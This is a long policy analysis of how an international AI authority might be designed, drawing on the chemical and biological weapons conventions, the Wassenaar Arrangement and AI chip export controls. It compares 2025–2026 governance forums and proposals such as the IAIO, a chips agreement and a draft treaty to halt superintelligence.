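Syria began cooperating with OPCW inspectors after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. By May 2026 the inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, received thousands of pages of documents, and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. But 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, prompting the new government to open an investigation. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing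 Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Under the 2021 decision, Syria had to complete every required measure to regain its rights. Members relaxed this condition in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Executive Council decide in the light of "any progress made" and added that this set no precedent. In May 2026 Syria had completed none of the measures. The Council restored its rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, as Abdulghany describes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) presents the decision as a reward for constructive engagement.

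There is a good case for that choice, since the new government had not hidden the weapons and was helping to find them. It also means that members can replace the conditions for lifting a sanction when the politics change. An AI treaty could explicitly allow rights to be restored in part, with each right tied to a specific step.

Survivors of chemical attacks took part in OPCW meetings in November 2026 (Ahmad, 2026, *Survivors of deposed regime's chemical attacks participate in OPCW meetings*). The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for emergency assistance to states under chemical attack, and a voluntary fund supports victims, but the convention gives survivors no right to claim compensation.

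### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. Many of its negotiators thought verification was impractical. The same fermenters can be used to make vaccines or weapons, and a few cells in a vial can grow into a large stock within days. Tracking quantities of material, as nuclear inspectors do, is of little use when the material reproduces itself, and model weights present a similar problem because they are easily copied.

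The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, as President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation.

From 1995, member states of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to facilities, investigations and a permanent organisation. They had a draft of about 200 pages by 2001, but the United States rejected it that July, arguing that the measures would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. The talks collapsed because the group worked by consensus. Supporters of the protocol accepted that inspectors might miss a hidden laboratory, but argued that a cheating state would at least have to keep its account consistent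 across declarations and visits, which would make cheating harder and riskier. Debates about AI verification involve the same disagreement over whether a system that catches some violations is worth having if it may also create false confidence.

The convention still relies on confidence-building measures, which are yearly reports on high-security laboratories, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks, past weapons programmes and related matters. Members agreed in 1986 to submit them, but well under half did so in a typical year until about 2020, and a little over half have done so since. Many reports are not public, and no one is responsible for checking them. Other governments can use them as a starting point for questions, but members face no consequence for failing to report, and a false report is likely to go unnoticed.

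Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty, including on verification. President Donald Trump proposed an AI-based verification system in September 2025. The group was still meeting in December 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the treaty had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also warned that AI was making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain.

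### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Export controls work differently from these treaties. A government requires its own companies to get a licence before selling certain goods abroad. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their licences through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949. Any member could veto another's sale of listed goods to the Soviet bloc.

CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China. They agree by consensus on two lists, one of weapons and one of dual-use goods. Each government then decides which sales to license, and no member can veto another's sale. A government that refuses to license a listed dual-use item tells the others, and a member that later approves an essentially identical sale is expected to report that too. The arrangement is not a treaty and has no inspectors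 or penalties.

The Wassenaar Arrangement changes its control lists by consensus, so any member can veto a change. Members have found it hard to agree on new controls since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In response, the United States and several partners have adopted matching national controls outside the arrangement, for example on quantum computers in 2024.

### Computer controls and the limits that kept rising

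CoCom and Wassenaar have already tried to control computers by performance, over several decades. In 1991 CoCom replaced an older measure, the processing data rate, with composite theoretical performance (CTP). The unit was the Mtops, or million theoretical operations per second. To calculate it, an exporter took the speed of each processor and adjusted it for word length, the number of bits the processor handles at once:

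adjusted speed = speed × (1/3 + word length/96)

A 64-bit processor counted in full and a 32-bit processor at two-thirds. The exporter then added the processors together, with a discount for each one after the first. In a shared-memory machine the discount was 25%, so four 64-bit processors of 1,000 Mtops each came to:

1,000 + 3 × 0.75 × 1,000 = 3,250 Mtops

From 1996 the United States required a licence to sell computers above 7,000 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second) to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. For military buyers the limit was 2,000. In 1999 an ordinary desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, exceeded the military limit. The government raised the civilian limit to 12,300 Mtops in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, 27 times the 1996 limit.

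Buyers could also get around the limits by purchasing many small computers and linking them. In 2006 Wassenaar members and the United States switched to adjusted peak performance (APP), in units called weighted teraflops, where one teraflop is a trillion FLOP per second:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak speed in teraflops)

The export-control rule weighted processor speed by 0.9 for vector processors, a specialised design common in supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others. This made it stricter for specialised machines than for clusters of ordinary processors. Regulators still had to raise the limit from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 70 by the early 2020s to keep up with the market.

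APP counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, which matter for simulating weapons and weather. AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or shorter. A chip could therefore be excellent for training AI but score modestly on APP, which governments had been updating for years. Regulators have to review what they measure as well as where they set the limit.

### US controls on AI chips

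In October 2022 the United States introduced controls on AI chips sold to China. They applied to chips that reached both a processing threshold and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second in their connections to other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same chip with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second.

A year later the government dropped the connection test and relied on total processing performance (TPP):

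TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

The main limit in US export controls on AI chips is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip, to stop sellers from replacing one large controlled chip with several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, just under a secondary limit of 2,400. But the H20 moved data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which helps in running a trained model. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well, and a few months later it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of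 the revenue from those sales.

The widest version of the controls never took effect. The "diffusion rule", issued in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies would have had almost free access, and countries under US arms embargoes, including China, almost none. Most other countries would each have had a default cap of 790 million TPP through 2027. In H100s, that is:

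790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 chips

Approved data centre operators could have exceeded the cap if they met security conditions. The rule also covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. Supporters had hoped the caps would make it harder to smuggle chips through third countries. Neither prediction was tested, because the caps never applied.

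Policy towards China then loosened. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. The same day, US prosecutors announced a case against a network accused of smuggling or trying to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Conditions included independent testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China relative to American sales.

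Export controls on AI chips can slow a rival's purchases, but one government sets the limits and can change them within months. The controls also apply mainly to shipments, so a company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one in a foreign data centre. If an international regime used chip access as a reward for compliance, the supplying governments would have to give up some of their freedom to change the limits, because states are unlikely to accept inspections in exchange for chips that one supplier can cut off at will.

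### Disclosure, questioning and remedies compared

| Regime | What it discloses | Who can demand answers | Remedy for an injured party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations to the OPCW and partly to other members; some reports to the public | OPCW inspectors, the Executive Council and the conference of members; any member through a challenge inspection | Assistance for victims, but no right to compensation; no claim against the OPCW for leaked secrets |
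| Biological Weapons Convention | Yearly reports from about half the members, many of them not public | Any member can call a consultative meeting or complain to the Security Council, subject to veto | Possible assistance from other states; no right to compensation |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Control lists to the public; refused licences and some sales to other members | Members can question one another, but none has to answer | None |
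| US controls on AI chips | Rules and limits to the public; individual licence decisions usually confidential | The Commerce Department can question exporters, and Congress can question the department | An exporter can appeal within the department, with little review by courts; a foreign government can only negotiate |

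## Choosing the members and the forum

The United States accounts for 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China for 15%, and all other countries for about 10%, according to the UN scientific panel. The founders of an AI authority could invite every state, form a coalition of willing states, or begin with an agreement between the United States and China. Each choice would cover a different share of this computing power and leave different people without a vote.

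### How much compute each grouping would cover

| Grouping | Share of compute covered | Who has no vote |
|---|---|---|
| All 193 UN members | Almost 100% | Taiwan, which is not a UN member |
| The United States and China | About 90% | The other 191 UN members |
| A coalition with the United States but not China | 75–85% | China and any other state that stays out |
| A coalition with China but not the United States | 15–25% | The United States and any other state that stays out |
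| A coalition with neither | At most 10% | Both powers and any other state that stays out |

The lower figure in each range is the leading country's own share, and the upper figure is the combined share if every country except its rival joins.

A US-China agreement would leave out 191 states with nearly 80% of the world's people. Malware or a pathogen could reach them as easily as the US or China, but they would have no vote on which models the two powers allowed.

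The 10% of compute outside such an agreement is still a large amount. If the panel's shares applied to the whole world stock of about 15 million H100 equivalents, the other countries would have:

15 million × 0.10 = 1.5 million H100 equivalents

That is enough for 75 clusters of 20,000 chips. In practice the chips are scattered among many owners, but a developer who wanted to escape the rules could try to rent some of them.

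A country's share also does not show who uses the chips. Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad, and the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 16 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A regime therefore needs rules both for compute on its members' territory and for compute that their companies rent elsewhere.

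### Forums open to every state

Universal membership gives everyone who may be harmed a part in making the rules, and it leaves developers no country to move to. The main difficulty is reaching agreement. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention worked by consensus and ended up with no inspectorate. Inviting every state also does not guarantee coverage, since a treaty binds only the states that join it.

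*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes two bodies the UN already has for AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. All 193 member states took part, along with companies and civil society groups. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which supplies the evidence, has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the panel's work. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

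Before the Geneva meeting, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. A universal body would probably have to offer capacity-building to persuade many governments to accept checks.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He was speaking at the end of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to agree to the framework.

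The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power.

Companies are represented in some of these forums. In July the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped launch a commission of about 44 members. Its members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and other firms, and its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. Executives on such a commission can influence its plans but are not accountable to it for their companies' models.

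### Coalitions

A coalition can act without waiting for the most reluctant governments and can admit others later, but without the United States or China it would reach at most a tenth of the compute. A coalition led by the United States would reach much more, but China could reasonably see it as an extension of US export controls.

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. The text on the Government of the Netherlands website, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six states and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. US Treasury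 Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

The nine states have at most 10% of the compute between them, but the declaration reaches further because several of the largest American developers signed it, even though their government did not. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

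Other parts are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing information about serious incidents. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, no deadlines and no penalties, and it appoints no body to check whether signatories keep their promises. Stanciuc reports that the French group CeSIA said it lacks teeth. That is a fair criticism of its enforcement, but the promise to disclose known risks is specific enough for a journalist or parliament to notice if a company breaks it.

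Leaders of more than twenty countries had issued their own call on 21 September. The Paris text lists a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" among the efforts it builds on. Such calls put political pressure on governments but do not bind them.

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its non-binding declaration has 24 signatories, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, where the lithography company ASML is based. Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, endorsed the principles in a separate statement, which is one way to involve it despite its exclusion from the UN.

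Pax Silica matters for oversight because its members make much of the equipment that AI depends on. In July the State Department offered funding for a platform that would track the origin of chips and other goods, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. An authority could use similar records to check where chips went, but the platform is meant to speed up trade.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. According to Asia Times (2026), China's AI partners at that month's Shanghai conference were 28 nations, mainly from the Global South. Chinese officials present the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation. It could give lower-income countries more influence than Pax Silica does, but without the United States it could cover at most a quarter of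 the compute.

**The G7 and the Council of Europe.** The G7's Hiroshima AI Process includes a voluntary framework under which developers report on their safety practices. Officials updated it in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention it in the texts they adopted in Évian in June. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it and requires them to provide remedies for human rights violations caused by AI systems. But it does not regulate compute, lets states exempt national security activities, and gives them much discretion over how to deal with private companies.

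### The US-China dialogue

A US-China agreement would cover 90% of AI compute with only two signatories. Both countries would also suffer from an uncontrolled pathogen or AI system. But the agreement would depend on relations between two rivals, and the rest of the world could do little if either withdrew.

The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI after a summit in 2023 and first met in Geneva in May 2024, according to 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from China's state broadcaster. Later that year their leaders affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to establish an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House said the next exchange would take place by November.

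Bessent said the November dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, set out a longer agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposed that the two sides define a "major risk", decide which incidents each must report and how quickly, and agree on what happens if one side doesn't.

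There appears to be no public report that a separate November round took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described it as due that month. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but mentions no military agreement. Because the accounts differ, neither government can easily hold the other to any promise made there.

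### Duties under the current arrangements

| Arrangement | Duty to disclose | Duty to answer questions | Duty to repair harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | None | None | None |
| Bridgetown Call and the call of 21 September | None | None | None |
| Paris Call | Political promise to disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to publish some test findings | To national authorities only | None, though signatories recognise a need for clearer liability law |
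| Pax Silica | None | None | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| US-China dialogue | Warnings about serious incidents, with no published rules | None | None |
| Council of Europe convention | States must require suitable transparency at home | States report to the other parties | States must provide remedies for human rights violations |

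The only binding duties in the table come from the Council of Europe convention, which was not written to control compute. No current arrangement requires governments to declare their AI chips to an international body or gives foreign victims a claim against developers.

### Why governments oppose or support binding rules

The United States is the most important opponent of binding rules. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He accepts that some bad elements of AI need careful management, but argues that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China. Bessent adds that American laboratories' lead is the best defence against cyberattacks using dangerous Chinese models.

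This position has some historical support. The Soviet Union cheated on its promises about biological weapons, and a state that keeps such promises can lose ground to one that doesn't. Voluntary arrangements can also start sooner than a treaty. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can choose to give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Other countries share some of this outlook. That month, 34 of them joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

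But competition is also a reason to want common limits. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Limits on both countries would reduce that risk, provided each could tell whether the other was complying. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how well verification would work. The American argument would be much weaker if inspectors could detect large violations in time, but otherwise a treaty might restrain only honest states.

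In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres argues for binding oversight. He says that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, and that AI companies should meet the same standard. He also told the Security Council that most states have had little say in the AI technologies that will shape their futures.

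China's leaders publicly support international rules. In July Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). As the weaker of the two leading powers and the main target of American export controls, China has an interest in rules that would also restrain the United States. But supporting shared rules is a much smaller commitment than letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

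The European Union has its own binding rules in the AI Act. In Geneva its representative called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU has since postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, although the transparency rules took effect in August. The EU supports international rules, but it has also joined Pax Silica, which is led by the United States, the government most opposed to such rules.

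Many lower-income states care less about whether rules are binding than about what they would receive in return. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Restrictions alone could preserve the lead of countries that already have the chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed a similar concern by promising members access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI treaty could offer computing time in regional pools to states that declare their own chips and admit inspectors.

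### Giving different states different roles

The founders could give members different duties. States that host large clusters could be required to declare them and admit inspectors, while all states could receive the findings, question the authority and bring claims for damage. The regime could then start with the United States and China and still give other countries some rights from the beginning. The duties should apply to any state that later builds a large enough cluster, because otherwise developers would have a reason to move.

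Some governments will object that this leaves the most important decisions to the two countries that most need oversight. Giving every state a vote would answer that objection, but the two powers might then refuse to join. If the founders offer them extra votes to get them to join, the rules should at least prevent either power from blocking an inspection on its own territory or suppressing a finding against itself. Otherwise a single veto could end the inspectors' work, as happened to the joint team investigating chemical attacks in Syria.

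## Choosing the powers of an international body

Once the founders have agreed on the members, they must also decide what the authority may do. It could publish scientific reports, set standards, certify governments, control the supply of chips or ban large training runs. Each power binds different people and requires a different amount of trust.

### Eight functions and four institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions an international body might perform. Four involve research and access: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing it. The other four involve rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper groups these functions into four possible institutions.

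| Institution | What it would do | Existing model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC | Political pressure; little research to draw on |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The UN aviation agency; the IAEA | Persuading states to join; keeping standards up to date |
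| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give underserved countries access | Gavi, which funds vaccines for low-income countries | Spreading dangerous technology along with useful technology |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the compute and models to work on safety | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models; drawing safety staff away from developers |

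The commission would have no power over anyone, and the UN's scientific panel already does much of what it would do. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers. In 2023, there was far less research on the risks of advanced AI.

The collaborative could give states access to its models as a reward for accepting rules. It could also use those models to repair security flaws in power grids or hospitals. But a model that is good at finding such flaws is also useful to an attacker, so Ho and colleagues suggest that the collaborative might have to exclude some states and restrict the movement of model weights.

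Only the governance organisation would make rules. It could monitor states by collecting their own reports, checking their laws and enforcement, or inspecting large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. They offer a set of options and do not claim that their grouping is the best. They do not specify the voting rules or budget, and they provide no route for complaints or redress.

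### How aviation, shipping and financial audits work

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, base their design on three bodies that audit governments instead of companies.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each state oversees aviation. Its audits cover five areas of regulation, including aviation law, and three areas of implementation, including licensing and the resolution of safety problems. ICAO can also demand information from a state. If the auditors doubt that a state can properly oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air navigation services, they can record a "Significant Safety Concern". ICAO publishes each state's level of compliance.

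National governments attach consequences to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which does not ground aircraft itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether a country meets them, and can bar that country's airlines from the United States if it does not. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if the licensing requirements meet ICAO's minimum. Governments whose airlines want to fly to these markets therefore have a strong reason to comply. ICAO also helps states that fall short. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

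The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states in a similar way. If a state stops meeting key standards, foreign ports may detain its ships or turn them away. Ships from other countries that call at its ports may also face expensive inspections and delays.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded by the G7 to combat money laundering, checks whether a country's laws follow 40 recommendations and whether its authorities achieve 11 outcomes in practice. The second check catches governments that pass laws but do not enforce them. FATF puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list.

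Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Neither comparison proves that audits caused the improvement. Aircraft became much safer over those 75 years, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that money laundering itself is hard to measure. But the FATF figures suggest that many governments will change their rules under this kind of pressure.

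### An organisation that certifies governments

The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states, not firms or projects. It would cover only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take much longer. To qualify, a state would have to adopt the international standards and show that it could enforce them. The standards might require three kinds of licence:

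- **Models.** A developer would need a licence to train and release a model above a compute threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP. It would tell the national regulator in advance about the training method, data and hardware, and the developer or an outside tester would assess the risks.
- **Firms.** A company training large models would have to demonstrate good security and a record of following the rules.
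- **Data centres.** An operator with more than, say, 1,000 data-centre chips would have to account for every chip it bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report frontier training by its customers.

A small state might not be able to afford a regulator with these skills. It could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, while keeping the power to punish them.

Participating states would use trade to penalise uncertified states. They would refuse AI products if any part of the supply chain involved AI from an uncertified state, and they could also stop selling chips to such states. But software is harder to control than ships or aircraft, and Trager and colleagues accept that customs and export rules would have to adapt.

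The organisation could make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, and each government would prefer to leave it to the others. With this condition, the restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would need to make an effort to avoid them. But if a very large market left, others might follow, because certification would be worth less.

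The IAIO's proposed board would include technical experts, civil society, and states with and without frontier developers. The organisation could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership. Trager and colleagues also ask national legislators to create penalties and liability for irresponsible development or release. Those laws might let people who are injured sue a developer in a national court, but would not let them sue the IAIO.

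### An agency joined to a chips agreement

Belfield would give international staff more direct access to companies than the IAIO would. His International AI Agency would set standards, monitor firms and their computing clusters, and promote access to AI. IAIO auditors would check whether national regulators were competent, while the agency's inspectors could eventually enter data centres. Belfield sees this as a difference of degree.

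The agency would develop in five phases. National AI safety institutes would first test new models, then share their data and methods. International summits would turn the common methods into standards. The agency would then compare companies' promises with independent findings and try out remote monitoring. It would begin trial inspections last, perhaps limited to randomly chosen chips in the largest clusters. Belfield notes that the IAEA had existed for 13 years before it had a model inspection agreement.

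The separate Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the standards by denying advanced chips to states that did not meet them. It would start with a registry in which each chip has a unique number. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could supply the first reports. A chain-of-custody rule would then make the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. Later chips could include hardware that confirms their location or stops them working without continued authorisation.

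Chips suit this kind of pressure because they go out of date within a few years, so a state could not rely on a stockpile for long. Most of the important suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and the agreement would need only a few active participants. But every essential supplier would have to refuse the same customers. Belfield assumed in 2024 that US export controls would continue for the foreseeable future, but the US government began to loosen those on China in 2025.

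### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group focused on the risk of human extinction from AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think the halt might have to last decades. Their draft agreement divides training runs by size.

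| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

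The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the main limit. The treaty would therefore stop companies from training new models at the frontier, though they could keep running existing ones.

States would have 120 days to place every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents in a declared and monitored site. They would update their register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

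Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. At 8-bit precision, each chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. If the owner achieves half that rate:

16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At that speed, an undeclared cluster just under the limit could reach the monitored range (10^22 operations) in about a week, but would take about two years to reach the banned range (10^24 operations).

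**Research.** Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, the capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take only 10^22 after about 4.2 years:

3^4.2 ≈ 100

The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that evade monitoring, and better AI chips. It permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it does not advance general abilities. Inspectors could interview researchers, track their employment, and work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the caps last.

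An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would decide by consensus and pay the regular budget. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections and maintain the list of approved techniques. Its Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and could be recalled by the Council. In an urgent case, the Director-General could change a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

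**Staged entry.** Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet want such a treaty. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding stricter duties as support grows. States could also declare their chips in stages. For example, they could declare sites with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents within ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty days. But a slower process would give a state more time to hide chips.

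The draft concentrates on new training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. If models could automate much of AI development, inspectors would also have to check what existing models were being used for. Scher and colleagues expect this to be harder and require more invasive measures.

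### The four designs compared

The first column covers only the governance organisation from the 2023 menu, since the other three institutions would not make rules.

| | Governance organisation | IAIO | Agency and chips agreement | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | States that adopt its standards | Certified states, which then bind their companies | Participating states and, through them, developers and chip suppliers | Member states and everyone under their jurisdiction |
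| What is checked | Possibly states' laws, enforcement and data centres | National rules and the ability to enforce them | Company commitments, chip transfers and eventually data centres | Chips, training runs, chip factories and research |
| Who decides | Left open | A mixed board; national regulators decide individual cases | Left open | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Who pays | Left open | Left open | Left open | Members of the Executive Council |
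| What is published | Standards | Standards; trading partners must also know who is certified | Company safety policies; probably test results, with some details removed | A public statement explaining any forcible action; most inspection data stays confidential |
| Who can complain | No procedure | No procedure for challenging certification | No procedure | Any member state; whistleblowers can report breaches |
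| Redress for injured people | None | Claims in national courts, if legislators create them | None; Belfield leaves liability aside | The dispute procedure is for states, and compensation is not among its listed remedies |

Of the four, only the IAIO has a proposed route to redress for individuals, and that route depends on national law. Someone injured abroad might still have no right to sue in the developer's country.

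### Secrets and espionage

Inspectors who learn how a leading company trains its models could pass that knowledge to a rival. Trager and colleagues address this risk by leaving inspections of the most advanced firms to the firms' own governments. International staff would see how the national regulator works without necessarily seeing a company's code.

That does not remove the problem, because the people who write the standards also need technical knowledge. Suppose a company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the compute. The IAIO would need to lower its threshold, but explaining why could reveal the discovery to competitors. Trager and colleagues suggest restricting such information to a few staff, punishing leaks, or letting a state recommend a standard without giving its reasons. They concede that these measures would probably not solve the problem completely. The arrangement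 also makes the IAIO depend on what governments choose to tell it about their own most valuable companies.

The draft treaty would create a much greater risk. For a training run in the monitored range, the state must give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data. Staff access would be logged, and inspectors could not remove storage devices. However, the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A company in France or India would have to trust two foreign governments as well as the inspectors.

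### Concentration of power

An authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI could also help a few governments dominate the rest. This objection applies most strongly to the draft treaty, under which the United States and China would appoint the authority's head, approve inspections and be able to veto the technical body's decisions. Inspectors from either country could refuse permission for a training run in any member state.

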